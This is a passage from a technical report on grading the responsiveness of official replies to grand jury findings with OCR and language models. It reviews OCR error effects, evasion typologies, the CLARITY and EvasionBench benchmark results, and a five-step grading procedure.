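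Scores also depend on the test pages. In *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), a system called TeleOCR scored 80.8 on clean pages and 59.9 on real-world ones. Blank fields can also inflate a score. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026), which tested models on 49 handwritten patient forms, treats accuracy without the empty fields as the more meaningful figure. On a reply form with four boxes for each recommendation, three should normally be empty, so a system that detected no ticks would still get 75% of the boxes right.

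Even a low word error rate can damage many replies. For a rough estimate, suppose a system gets 2% of words wrong, and a reply's grade depends on five marks: the word "not", a date, a ticked box and two reference numbers. If each mark has a 2% chance of damage, independently of the others, all five survive with probability 0.98⁵, or about 0.904, so about 9.6% of replies have at least one damaged mark. Respondents to the Orange County jury gave about twenty answers each. At this rate, 87% of letters with twenty answers would contain at least one damaged reply.

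Real errors cluster on bad pages, under stamps and in handwriting, so they are not independent. If all the errors fell on one reply in ten, and the system got 20% of the words in those replies wrong, only 6.7% of all replies would have at least one damaged mark, although many of those would have several. The calculation also assumes that a tick or a reference number is as easy to read as an ordinary word. If each decisive mark had a 5% chance of damage instead, the share of replies with a damaged mark would rise to 22.6%.

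Some of this damage would not change a grade. If the software misreads "30 June" as "20 June", a promise to publish figures is still responsive, but anyone who checks on it later will look ten days too early.

### What happens when a model reads damaged text

*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces OHRBench, a benchmark that measures how OCR errors affect language models that answer questions from documents. It has 8,561 page images, including legal and administrative ones, and 8,498 questions. The researchers ran the same questions on carefully corrected text and on the output of several OCR systems.

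In the full test, where software first had to search a collection for the right passage, even the best OCR system lowered the final score by 14%. A grader gets the reply directly, so the more relevant result comes from a part of the test where the model received the correct page. There the average score was 43.9 out of 100 with clean text and 37.5 with the best OCR. The score fell by 20 points on questions about charts, which few replies contain, but by only 5 points on questions about plain text, from 49.4 to 44.4.

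Reading order was a bigger problem. Some questions required joining paragraphs that the page layout had separated. Models scored 28.2 on these with clean text and 29.5 with text from a system that analyses the layout in separate stages, but only 11.6 with text from the vision-language model that had done best overall. Many respondents used a table with the jury's findings on the left and their own replies on the right. Software that reads straight across such a table will mix the findings with the replies.

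When Zhang and colleagues increased the misreadings from mild to severe, most models' performance fell by nearly half. Messy formatting did much less harm, and it affected larger models less than smaller ones. Most of the models tested were small, and current models would probably recover more of the damaged words. But no model can recover a date that the OCR has replaced with another plausible date.

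Sun and colleagues chose 570 documents that are hard for OCR, and their results suggest that losing meaningful formatting can do more harm than misreading text. Where watermarks covered the text, OCR accuracy averaged 80.5%, but the language model still answered 90.2% of questions correctly because it could fill the gaps from context. Where underlining, colour or crossing-out carried meaning, OCR accuracy was slightly higher, at 82.9%, but only 52.8% of answers were correct. In one breakdown of this second group, the search step lost about 11 points and answer accuracy fell by 41, so most of the harm would also affect a grader that does no searching. These results are a worst case, because the questions for this group were written to ask about formatting. Most replies don't depend on formatting, but those with a ticked box or a crossed-out word do.

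None of these studies graded replies to oversight findings. A grade is also coarser than the answer to a factual question, so fewer errors in the text should change it, though some one-word errors still would.

### Splitting the letter and matching the replies

With readable text in hand, the software has to find where each reply begins and ends. Grand Jury Labs has met more than 15 formats of response and says that its extraction still produces errors, but gives no rate. Suppose the Sheriff must answer findings F1, F2 and F5 and recommendations R1 and R4, and sends this letter:

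> F1 and F5: The Department agrees.
>
> F2: See response to R1.
>
> R1 (By 30 June the Sheriff should publish monthly jail occupancy figures): The Department values transparency and continues to evaluate its reporting practices.

The opening line answers two findings, so the software should copy it to both. If a shared paragraph gives a reason that concerns only one finding, the grader can mark it responsive for that finding and evasive for the other.

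The reply to F2 only refers to the reply to R1, so a grader given it alone would probably mark it as evasive. The software should fetch the reply to R1 and pass both to the grader, with a note that the respondent used a cross-reference. It should stop following references if the reply to R1 refers back to F2.

The reply to R1 repeats the jury's recommendation, as respondents often do. The software can compare the repeated text with the published report to confirm the recommendation's number, but it must then remove that text from the reply. Otherwise, the grader may mistake the jury's words, "publish monthly jail occupancy figures" by "30 June", for a commitment by the Department.

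OCR errors in reference numbers do a lot of harm because the numbers are short and have little context to correct them. If OCR reads "F2" as "F5", a sensible answer is matched to the wrong finding and looks irrelevant. A missed heading can merge two replies or shift every later reply by one place. If several replies in a row from one letter are graded evasive, a reviewer should therefore check the matching before concluding that the respondent was evasive.

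Some letters refer to attachments, which may be missing from the file. Others contain answers from several bodies, so the software has to track which body gave each answer. In Los Angeles County, according to Grand Jury Labs, the chief executive's office compiles departments' responses into a single item for the Board of Supervisors. San Francisco avoids most of these difficulties by sending respondents a spreadsheet with a menu of permitted answers.

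In the invented letter, the Sheriff doesn't answer R4. Software that only collects replies would miss the omission. To catch it, the software has to start from the jury's report, list every finding and recommendation that each respondent must answer, and check each one for a reply. Grand Jury Labs plans such a coverage check for its proposed reply template, along with a warning when a respondent refers to an item the jury didn't assign to it.

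| What the software finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| A readable reply with a matching number | Send it to the grader |
| A reference to another reply | Send both replies to the grader and note the reference |
| A reference to an attachment that is not in the file | Leave the reply ungraded and ask for the attachment |
| A reply it cannot read reliably | Leave the reply ungraded and show a person the page |
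| No reply | Ask a person to search the letter before recording "no reply" |

The last row needs a person to check whether the institution failed to answer, which may break the law, or the software just missed a heading.

### Tests to run before relying on the grades

The most direct test is to grade the same replies from both scanned and clean text and count how many grades change. *MultiOCR-QA* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) used this design for question answering, with about 60,000 questions on historical texts that exist in both raw and corrected form.

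An oversight body might start with 200 replies. Someone types each one from the page image, and the grader then grades the typed text and the OCR output with the same instructions. Correcting the OCR output, as Zhang and colleagues' annotators did, is faster than typing from the image and works well for garbled words, but people correcting existing text are much more likely to miss fluent text that the OCR software made up.

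A grader can also give identical text different grades, so the body should grade the clean versions twice. If 14 of the 200 grades differ between scanned and clean text, and 5 differ between the two clean runs, the scans account for roughly nine changed grades, or 4.5% of the total. The body should break this count down by type of page and by direction, since changing a responsive reply's grade to evasive is an accusation. If all nine come from 30 forms with tick boxes, the typed letters are fine and the forms need a different method.

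Sending the grader the page image along with the text gives it a chance to notice a tick or a crossing-out that the OCR lost. The evidence on how much this helps is mixed:

- In *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (2026), models did better with page images than with OCR text alone. For about 19–25% of questions, one kind of input led to a right answer and another to a wrong one.
- *OCR or Not?* (2026) found that adding OCR text to the image brought Gemini models little or no benefit.
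- Sun and colleagues replaced the text with page images and saw average accuracy fall from 74% to 53%, although it rose from 40% to 52% on documents whose formatting carried meaning.

Models and documents differ too much for a general rule on whether to grade from the extracted text or the page image. A cautious body could grade each reply once from each, and have a person look at the page wherever the grades differ. Since grading twice costs more, the body might do it only for forms and handwritten pages.

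Comparing the output of two OCR systems can also catch invented text. Gardella and colleagues noticed that different models filled the same illegible patch with different words, which suggests that disagreement is a useful warning. A character-based system may get a quarter of the words wrong on a poor scan, so comparing the full text would flag almost every such page. It makes more sense to compare only decisive details, such as "not", dates, reference numbers and ticks. Telling a vision-language model to copy errors exactly as they appear also helps somewhat. In Lee and colleagues' tests on two models, this instruction removed roughly 30–50% of the extra errors that altered text caused, but slightly increased errors on clean pages.

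Software can estimate OCR quality without a clean copy of the text. OCRerrcr, a small model described in *Common Corpus* (2025), marks words that are probably OCR errors. It was trained on about 1,000 documents with errors labelled by hand. An oversight body could use it to set aside replies with too many marked words. It should be good at spotting errors like "Departrnent", but it doesn't compare the text with the scanned image, so it would probably miss fluent text that the OCR software made up.

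A reviewer who checks the grader's quotation should look for it on the page image rather than in the text file, because the text file will include any words the OCR added by mistake.

When these checks show that the text is unreliable, the reply should stay ungraded until a person has read it. Calling it evasive would blame the respondent for a bad scan, and any agencies that still send paper would be blamed more often. An ungraded reply should not count as responsive either, because a respondent could then improve its record by sending worse scans. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that training can improve how a model handles unreadable text. On identity cards, invoices and prescriptions with degraded text, its small model beat GPT-4o by about 28 percentage points at answering without making things up. Until models can do this dependably, the software around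 the grader has to determine whether a reply can be graded, and the published results should give the number of ungraded replies for each respondent.

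## Recognising evasive answers: the categories and how accurately models apply them

Once a grader has accurate text, it has to decide whether the reply answers the point. Open refusals are fairly easy to recognise, but replies that look like answers and aren't are harder. Researchers have mostly studied these in political interviews.

### Open refusal and covert evasion

The sociologist Steven Clayman examined more than 100 British and American broadcast interviews for *Answers and evasions* (2001). Politicians who openly resisted a question nearly always gave a reason, saying that nobody had the information yet, that negotiations were under way, or that they never commented on such matters. Others resisted covertly, by talking as if they were answering.

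Speakers can make an evasive answer seem responsive by repeating words from the question. For example, an interviewer asked Arthur Scargill, the British miners' leader, to explain the difference between his Marxism and a colleague's Communism. Scargill began with "The difference is" and then contrasted the press's description of him with his own.

Another way to evade a question is to answer a narrower one. In 1995 an interviewer asked John Deutch, the US deputy defense secretary, whether American troops had been exposed to chemical weapons in the Gulf War. Deutch denied "widespread use". The interviewer asked about any use at all, and Deutch denied "offensive use". When the interviewer asked about accidental exposure, Deutch went back to denying that it was widespread.

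Written replies can do the same. Suppose a jury finds that inmates at the county jail missed doses of medication, and the Sheriff's Department replies that it "found no evidence of systematic failures to provide medication". The reply uses the jury's vocabulary but denies systematic failures, which the jury never alleged. The jury would have to write another letter to follow up, whereas Deutch's interviewer could ask again within seconds.

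The psychologist Peter Bull has spent decades cataloguing ways of not replying to a question, and had identified 43 by the time of *The analysis of political equivocation by British political leaders* (2025). In *The evasive communicative style of Theresa May*, Bull reports that May, as prime minister, explicitly answered only 11% of the questions that the opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn asked in 23 sessions of Prime Minister's Questions. Of her other responses, 43% ignored the question, 26% changed it, 19% claimed or implied that she had already answered, and 16% acknowledged the question without answering it. Bull counts all four techniques as covert. A county department could claim to have already answered a finding by writing "See our response to last year's report", when that response didn't answer it either, or could acknowledge a finding without answering it by thanking the jury for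 raising an important issue.

May also made political points in 92% of these responses, so she must often have used several techniques at once. A grader that has to choose a single technique would miss some of them. This hardly matters for most oversight bodies, because they need to know whether the reply contains an answer, and the name of the technique mainly helps to explain the grade.

Clayman's interviews also show how a grader could mistake an answer for an evasion. A politician who was asked about the attractions of a work-for-benefits scheme spent three sentences attacking the existing system before getting to them. The full reply answered the question, but anyone who had stopped reading after the second sentence would have called it a dodge. Official replies often start with a paragraph of background, so a grader needs to read the whole reply before concluding that the answer is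 missing.

### The nine types in the CLARITY task

SemEval is a yearly competition in which research teams test their software on the same language problems. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these problems, CLARITY, in which software classifies US presidents' answers to interviewers into nine types, arranged in three groups. The table below applies these types to the jail example, using invented replies to the question "Will the Department publish monthly jail occupancy figures by 30 June?"

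| Group | Type | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | "The Department will publish monthly figures from 30 June." |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | "Our web team will have the monthly occupancy page ready by 30 June." |
| Ambivalent | General | "The Department will improve public access to information about the jail." |
| Ambivalent | Partial | "The Department will publish monthly figures for one of its two jails." |
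| Ambivalent | Deflection | "Occupancy figures would only show how badly the county has underfunded the jail." |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | "Our deputies serve this community with dedication around the clock." |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | "The Department cannot comment while litigation about the jail is pending." |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | "The Department does not know whether it will be able to publish the figures." |
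| Clear non-reply | Clarification | "Does the jury want the figures to include inmates held for other counties?" |

*ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), one team's report, explains that each type belongs to exactly one group. Software that assigns a type therefore also assigns its group.

A respondent declines to answer when it won't say what it will do about a recommendation, which is different from refusing the recommendation. "The Department will not publish the figures" would be an explicit reply, because it tells the jury what the Department will do.

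The three groups classify answers by clarity, which doesn't match the division between responsive and evasive replies. The web team's reply gives the jury nearly everything it wants to know, yet it falls in the same ambivalent group as the tribute to the deputies, which gives it no information. The clear non-replies are also mixed, because a Department that claims ignorance can still be responsive if it explains what it is checking and when it will decide. An oversight body using these categories would therefore have to sort the nine types into its own levels rather than treat "ambivalent" as another word for evasive.

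The Sheriff's original reply, that the Department "values transparency and continues to evaluate its reporting practices", is hard to classify. It could be General, because reporting practices include occupancy figures, or Dodging, because it doesn't mention publishing them. An oversight body would call it evasive either way.

### How well people and models apply the CLARITY categories

The dataset has 3,756 question-answer pairs from 287 White House interview transcripts, dated 2006 to 2023, according to *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026). Interviewers often ask several things at once, so the organisers split compound questions and collected a separate label for each part. Three annotators who were not political experts did the labelling, and an expert settled cases where all three disagreed.

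All three annotators labelled roughly 300 of the answers, which allowed Thomas and colleagues to measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. It was 0.64 for the three groups and 0.48 for the nine types. Agreement varied a great deal with the pair of categories involved:

- For clear replies against clear non-replies it was 0.97.
- For clear non-replies against ambivalent replies it was 0.71.
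- For clear replies against ambivalent replies it was 0.65.

People hardly ever mistake an open refusal to answer for an answer. They have much more trouble deciding whether a vague answer is clear enough. Across groups, the hardest pair of types to separate was General and Explicit, at 0.58. This makes grading official replies difficult, since a large share of the doubtful ones will be vague statements on the right subject.

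The competition scored software by *macro-F1*. For each category, F1 combines precision (P), the share of the software's labels that are right, with recall (R), the share of true cases it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores across the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. This matters because the categories are very uneven in size. In the training data, 59% of answers were ambivalent, 31% were clear replies and 10% were clear non-replies, according to *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026). Labelling every answer in such a set as ambivalent would give 59% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.25.

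The best team scored 0.89 on the three groups, and the second and third teams scored 0.85. (One passage of the organisers' paper gives 0.85 as the top score, but the abstract and the leaderboard both give 0.89.) On the nine types, the best team scored 0.68, the runner-up scored 0.61, and the median was about 0.52. The winner used a language model in several stages, which is more elaborate than most oversight bodies would want to build.

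A better guide to what they could expect is the third-placed team's result. In *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), the team gave Grok and Gemini detailed definitions of the nine types and worked out the group from the type. Each model, used alone and asked five times per answer, scored between 0.81 and 0.83 on the three groups in the final test. Both had scored about 0.78 on an earlier set of 308 answers. The final test had only 237 answers, so the chance selection of answers could easily move a score by 0.04 or more. The teams that finished second to eleventh all scored between 0.80 and 0.85, so their order may depend a good deal on luck.

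Software also tended to make the same mistakes as people. The Duluth team, which used a smaller trained model and scored 0.76, found that its system mostly confused ambivalent answers with clear replies.

The scores on the nine types are harder to interpret because the organisers marked them generously. *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) explains that three annotators each labelled the type of every answer in the 308-item set, and software got credit for matching any of their labels. If the annotators had called one answer General, Dodging and Deflection, any of the three would have counted as correct. This is a sensible way to handle real ambiguity, but it means 0.68 probably overstates how well the winning software would match any one reviewer.

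Some types are also very rare. Partial answers made up only 2% of the dataset. If the final test had the same proportion, it contained about five, and recognising one more could have raised a team's overall score by one or two points.

In *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), a combination of language models scored 0.80 on the groups and 0.59 on the types, which is a typical drop. The leaderboard lists the organisers' baseline, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, at 0.68 on both. The baseline's figure for the types may be a mistake, because every team that scored above 0.5 on the groups and also attempted the types scored at least 0.1 lower on the types. If it is, the winning team beat the baseline on the types by more than the leaderboard shows.

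For most purposes, it makes sense to have a grader report its decision at the coarser level. The grader can still give the type in its explanation, where a reviewer can ignore it if it is wrong.

### Executives' answers on earnings calls

The EvasionBench dataset, in which Ma and colleagues settled for three levels of evasion, tests a similar skill on answers from company executives. Its test set has 1,000 human-labelled exchanges from 319 listed companies, taken from the telephone calls in which analysts question managers when a company announces its results. A typical answer is about 130 words long, close to the length of many official replies.

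The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for five of the twelve models that Ma and colleagues tested.

| Model | Fully evasive | Intermediate | Direct | All levels (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva-4B | 92.4 | 80.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0 | 78.3 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.5 | 79.3 | 82.4 | 84.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 89.6 | 74.7 | 84.4 | 82.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.2 | 76.1 | 75.4 | 80.9 |

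Ma and colleagues trained a small model, Eva-4B, to recognise evasive answers, using 84,000 examples labelled by larger models. It came first, classifying 84.8% of the answers correctly, but Gemini 3 Flash managed 84.6%, and a difference of two answers in 1,000 is too small to show that Eva-4B is better. GPT-5.2 classified about 40 fewer per 1,000 correctly, which is more likely to reflect a real difference. Some general-purpose models did much worse, with Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both scoring about 67%, so an oversight body can't assume that every well-known model is accurate enough.

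All five models were good at recognising fully evasive answers. Four were weakest on the middle level, while GPT-5.2 was slightly weaker on direct answers than on the middle level. The middle level also caused most of the disagreements between the two people who labelled the same 100 answers. Judged against the first person's labels, the second would have scored 89 on macro-F1, only about four points more than the best models, and that gap is uncertain with 100 answers.

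The test set is artificial in that each level makes up a third of it. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research that found non-answers to about 11% of analysts' questions. Suppose a grader catches 92% of fully evasive answers and wrongly flags 4% of the others. If a third of the answers were fully evasive, as in the test set, about 92% of its flags would be right. If only 11% were, about 74% of its flags would be right, and about a quarter of the respondents it flagged would have a legitimate complaint.

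#### What the errors look like

Ma and colleagues read all 152 of Eva-4B's errors but did not do the same for the larger models. Many of the errors were shared, though. About a third were on answers that five or six of the top models also got wrong, and only about a tenth were unique to Eva-4B.

Just over half of the errors were direct answers that Eva-4B classified as intermediate, typically because the executive had hedged. For example, one analyst asked whether something was still expected to happen, and the executive said, "We do expect it to occur soon." The human label was direct, but Eva-4B's was intermediate. The definitions may have contributed to these errors, since they list hedging phrases such as "I think" among the signs of an intermediate answer.

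This error could be very common with official replies, because public bodies hedge by habit. For example, "The Department anticipates publishing monthly figures by 30 June, subject to testing" is a good answer to the jury. A grader should therefore be instructed to ignore hedging unless it changes the commitment. "Subject to funding" might well change it, if the Department has no funding and does not say when it will apply for any.

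In the second, opposite pattern, analysts asked for a number, and executives described specific actions without giving one. Eva-4B labelled these answers direct because they were full of detail, while the human annotators labelled them intermediate because the number was missing. For example, a jury might ask the Sheriff how many inmates missed medical appointments last year. The Department might give a true and useful reply, saying that it has hired two nurses, bought new scheduling software and begun weekly meetings with the clinic, but still not give the number.

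This second error is more worrying for an oversight body, because nobody is likely to complain about a grade that is too high. A respondent marked down for hedging will probably complain, and somebody will check the grade.

One remedy is to make the grader identify what the jury asked for before it reads the reply. EvasionBench distinguishes questions that ask for a quantity, a time, a yes or no, or a reason. If the grader identifies a request for a quantity, it can search the reply for one. Ma and colleagues did not test this remedy, but a reviewer could easily check the result.

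### Measuring relevance without any labels

CLARITY and EvasionBench both depend on people labelling hundreds of answers. Alvarez and Morrier (2025), in *Measuring the Quality of Answers in Political Q&As with Large Language Models*, found a way to score answers without labels. If an answer addresses a question, somebody who saw only the question should be able to pick that answer out from answers to other questions. A vague answer would be hard to pick out because it would fit many questions equally well.

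Their software turns each question and each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. It then compares the two lists by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. Alvarez and Morrier trained the model to find the true answer to each question among a batch of K answers. For question xᵢ, the model gives the true answer yᵢ the probability

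P(yᵢ | xᵢ) = exp(α cos(xᵢ, yᵢ)) / [exp(α cos(xᵢ, y₁)) + … + exp(α cos(xᵢ, y_K))]

where α is a fixed number that controls how sharply the model favours the closest match. Training raises this probability by moving questions closer to their own answers and further from everyone else's. Afterwards, the cosine similarity between a question and its answer serves as the answer's score.

They applied this to 58,343 exchanges from 2006 to 2021 in Question Period, the daily session in which Canadian members of parliament question the government. They trained the model on only 5% of the exchanges, partly so that it would not learn to treat ministers' favourite evasions as the natural answers to certain questions. Most answers were at least moderately relevant, and far more relevant than randomly matched ones. Questions about ethics, broken promises and spending scandals tended to get the least relevant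 answers from both Conservative and Liberal governments.

To check the scores, Alvarez and Morrier labelled 500 exchanges by hand. Full replies had an average similarity of 0.627, intermediate replies 0.545 and non-replies 0.433. The averages are in the right order but close together, given that individual scores ran from slightly below zero to about 0.95. The measure can show that one group of answers is more relevant than another, but it would be a poor basis for telling a particular department that its reply was evasive.

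Even the non-replies were generally more relevant than random answers, as Clayman's work would suggest. A politician who repeats the words of a question or answers a narrower version of it stays on topic. Alvarez and Morrier acknowledge that a reply could score well by rephrasing the question and adding nothing. In the highest-scoring exchange in their data, a government member asked about benefits for injured veterans and mentioned payments of $4,000 to $6,000 a month. The government's answer repeated the figures and praised the questioner.

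The measure could also fail in the other direction with official replies. California prescribes which answers respondents may give, so thousands of them write some version of "The respondent agrees with the finding." That answer is complete and lawful, but nobody could tell from it which finding it addresses. A reply such as "The Department shares the jury's interest in publishing monthly jail occupancy figures" commits the Department to nothing, yet it would be easy to match to its recommendation.

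The method could still help assess the reasons given for a refusal. Once the software has removed the standard phrases, what remains should be an explanation that fits this recommendation better than others. If the Department's explanation would suit many other recommendations equally well, a reviewer should look at it. A project with a large unlabelled archive, such as Ungovr's, could run this check cheaply and use the results to decide what to read first.

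### Applying these results to official replies

Grand juries and auditors mostly make statements, rather than asking questions like those that presidents and executives answer. The simplest solution is to turn each statement into a question. A finding that "the jail's medical records are incomplete" becomes "Does the Department agree that the jail's medical records are incomplete, and if not, which part does it dispute?" A recommendation becomes a question about whether the respondent will carry it out by the date the oversight body gave.

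The question needs careful wording, because a loose one makes evasion easier. If someone turns the jail recommendation into "Will the Department improve its reporting?", a plain yes would count as a clear reply even though it doesn't address the occupancy figures. The grader should also see the original recommendation. Splitting compound recommendations should help too. In earlier experiments on the presidential interviews, models scored up to 0.16 higher on F1 when the interviewer asked only one thing.

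Some official replies don't fit obviously into any of the nine types. A respondent that says a matter "requires further analysis" has clearly told the jury that it is undecided, but not whether it will act. Depending on the question's wording, that could be an explicit reply, a general one or a claim of ignorance. Presidents can leave a decision open too, but California law provides "further analysis" as one of four answers, so a grader needs a specific rule for it.

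Preparation probably matters more than any of this, because several managers and a lawyer may read a county department's draft before anyone signs it. One of them would probably notice if the reply changed the subject. They would be less likely to remove a narrow denial or a promise that covers only half of the recommendation, and a lawyer might add one. If so, official replies will contain fewer of the dodges that made up 21% of the CLARITY dataset and more of the partial answers that made up 2%. The published scores provide very little evidence of how well models recognise partial answers.

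Careful drafting can also mislead human readers. *Subtext Beats Text*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes research in which listeners thought better of speakers who answered a similar question fluently than of those who answered the actual question clumsily. Listeners noticed more dodges when they paid attention to whether the answers were relevant. If the same is true of readers, the people who set the reference labels should have the finding in front of them and be told specifically to check the reply against it.

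Official replies also assume more local knowledge. Suppose the Department answers the jury's recommendation with "The Department adopted Policy 902 on 1 May." If Policy 902 requires monthly publication of occupancy figures, this is close to a full answer. A grader without access to the policy would probably label the reply evasive, as would most members of the public. The grader could instead report that it needs the document, as it would for a missing attachment.

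All of these scores come from models released by early 2026, and some of the models are several years old. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes with hedged answers and missing numbers, since the human label was usually clear and the model got it wrong. They have less room to improve on vague answers, where two careful people often choose different labels. A model that scored 98 on EvasionBench would agree with the first annotator more often than the second annotator did, which might only mean that it had learned the first annotator's habits.

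## Running the grader: prompts, checks and combining models

Splitting the grading into five steps gives a reviewer something to check at each step. If software gives a model the recommendation and the reply and asks only "Is this responsive?", a reviewer who doubts the answer has nothing to check. The table applies the five steps to the Sheriff's reply that the Department "values transparency and continues to evaluate its reporting practices". The results are invented.

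| Step | Result for the Sheriff's reply |
|---|---|
| 1. State what the recommendation asks for, before reading the reply | A commitment to publish monthly jail occupancy figures by 30 June |
| 2. Quote the words that supply it, or record that none do | None |
| 3. Name the type of evasion and derive the grade from it | General, therefore evasive |
| 4. Recheck doubtful grades | One of three runs gave Implicit, so the software ran a recheck. It found no commitment, and the grade stayed evasive |
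| 5. Save the reasons, model version and prompt | All three runs, the recheck, the exact model version, the full prompt and the date |

Nobody has published a test of the whole procedure on official replies, so the evidence for the separate steps comes from CLARITY, earnings calls, and studies of models that mark essays or review scientific papers.

### Steps 1 and 2: the request and the quotation

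A model that reads a reply alongside the recommendation may misinterpret the recommendation. The Sheriff's reply, for example, is about reporting practices, and the model may assume the recommendation is too. To prevent this, the software can send the model the recommendation alone and store its one-sentence statement of the request. A person can check that sentence once and use it for every respondent, which would have saved a lot of work on the Orange County report, which went to 36 respondents.

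*KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* offers a useful prompt for this step. It instructs GPT-5.2 to decide whether each answer supplies the "requested commitment", meaning the specific yes or no, person, time, place, number, policy stance or plan that the question asked for. An answer that supplies the commitment, even indirectly, cannot count as dodging or deflection. If a question asks for a yes or no and a reason, a bare yes is incomplete. An indirect answer counts if a reasonable listener could state the commitment in one sentence without guessing. "Our web team will have the monthly occupancy page ready by 30 June" passes that test, but the Sheriff's reply does not.

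With this prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 on CLARITY's three groups and 0.50 on its nine types, which put the team around the middle of both tables. The team did not run the prompt without the rule, so the scores don't show whether the rule helped.

Kawada (2026), in *AsymVerify at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, got 0.85 on the groups with the same model and 237 answers. Kawada's prompt also made the model consider what information the question sought and whether the answer provided it, so that idea can't explain the gap. But Kawada had the model reason at length and rechecked uncertain labels, whereas the KCLarity team sent questions in batches and asked for labels without explanations. In *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, turning on extended reasoning improved results for both model families that the team accessed online. An oversight body should therefore probably send one reply at a time and let the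 model reason before it grades.

The evidence on adding worked examples to the prompt is less clear. A prompt with 27 examples did best among the clarity experiments in *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6*. The ttda704 team, however, scored 0.515 on the nine types with nine examples and a structured list of categories, and 0.513 with no examples and a plain list, a difference well within chance.

No one has directly tested whether step 2, making a model quote the reply, improves its grades. The best reason to expect some benefit is the mistakes models make without quoting. The ttda704 team's best system labelled about a fifth of the dodges and about a fifth of the general answers as Implicit, finding a commitment where the human annotators saw none. Requiring a model to copy out the words that contain the commitment should make this mistake less likely.

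Software can also check automatically that the quoted words appear in the reply. This catches invented quotations but not irrelevant ones. For example, the phrase "continues to evaluate its reporting practices" appears in the Sheriff's letter but supplies nothing the jury asked for. A second call could give the model only the request and the quotation, without the polite text around it, and have it judge whether the quotation answers the request.

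### Step 3: the type before the grade

TeleAI, the team that won both parts of CLARITY, never had its model choose among the three groups directly. Thomas and colleagues describe how the team worked out the type in three stages:

1. The model sorted each answer into Clarification, Claims ignorance, Declining to answer or "other", and gave its confidence.
2. If it had chosen one of the three non-replies without high confidence, it looked again at all nine types. This time the prompt included definitions, advice on the likely confusions and examples of borderline cases.
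3. It sorted the "other" answers into the six remaining types, with a similarly tailored prompt.

The software then looked up each type's group, which produced the winning score of 0.89. Four of the top seven teams derived the group from the type this way. Teams that treated the two tasks separately mostly scored between 0.72 and 0.80, though a few did better.

Thomas and colleagues infer that models reason more easily about specific types than about clarity in general. This is plausible because "Ambivalent" covers five quite different behaviours, and a model can compare an answer with a definition of deflection more easily than with a broad idea of ambivalence. Many mistakes about the type also leave the group label correct, because a General answer labelled as Deflection still counts as ambivalent.

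But the teams also differed in their models, prompts and effort, so the ranking doesn't show the effect of this choice alone. The KCLarity team tested it separately with RoBERTa-large, a small trained model, and got 0.658 when predicting the group directly and 0.661 when deriving it from the type. RoBERTa does not write out reasoning, so a large language model might benefit more from predicting the type first. Still, Kawada came second while predicting the group directly, with the nine types listed in the prompt for guidance. The KCLarity and ttda704 teams both derived the group from the type and finished well below the top.

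The organisers' baseline was also stronger than it appeared on the leaderboard. According to *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, the organisers revised its score from 0.68 to 0.82 on the groups, and to 0.57 on the types. Only seven teams matched or beat the revised score on the groups.

There is a better reason for an oversight body to start with the type, which is that people can see and change the rule that turns it into a grade. One possible rule, for a scale with three levels of responsiveness, is:

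| Type | Grade |
|---|---|
| Explicit, Implicit | Responsive |
| Partial | Middle level |
| Claims ignorance, Clarification | Responsive if the reply states what the respondent still needs to know and when it will decide; otherwise evasive |
| General, Deflection, Dodging, Declining to answer | Evasive |

The software, not the model, should apply this table, so that no reply can be graded both "Dodging" and "responsive". If the body later decides that implicit promises aren't good enough, it can recalculate every grade without running the model again. The checklist for each position still applies, because an explicit refusal without a reason answers the recommendation but gives the jury nothing to examine.

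The table also shows which labelling errors would change a grade. The ttda704 team's best system labelled 42% of Implicit answers as Explicit, but that would not change any grades here, and neither would confusing General with Dodging. Labelling a General answer as Implicit would cause an evasive reply to be graded as responsive, so an oversight body should concentrate its rechecks on that error.

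### Step 4: rechecking doubtful grades

Kawada's system, AsymVerify, rechecks only the labels that the model is less sure of. In the first pass the model assigns one of the three groups and states its confidence from 0 to 1. If the confidence is at least 0.95, the label stands. Otherwise the software sends the answer to one or both of two further passes:

- The *downgrade* pass takes answers labelled as clear replies or clear non-replies. If reasonable readers could disagree about what the speaker said, the label becomes ambivalent.
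- The *upgrade* pass takes answers labelled ambivalent, including any that the first check has just downgraded. If the first substantive sentence answers the question, the label becomes clear reply.

Both passes involve the ambivalent group because models, like people, make most of their errors there.

In one of Kawada's examples, an interviewer asked a president whether he was committed to building 700 miles of border fence. The president said yes, then talked about building it where it would work. The first pass labeled this answer ambivalent, with a confidence of 0.85, because of the qualifications. The upgrade pass corrected the label because the answer began with "Yes".

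Kawada measured the effect of each pass on 308 answers. With the model GLM-4.7, 53% of the answers needed only the first pass, and the full system made 457 calls to the model instead of the 924 needed to run every pass on every answer. Macro-F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.73, but accuracy fell from 77.6% to 75.3%. The rechecks found more of the rarer clear replies and non-replies, which raised macro-F1, but they also changed some correct labels to wrong ones.

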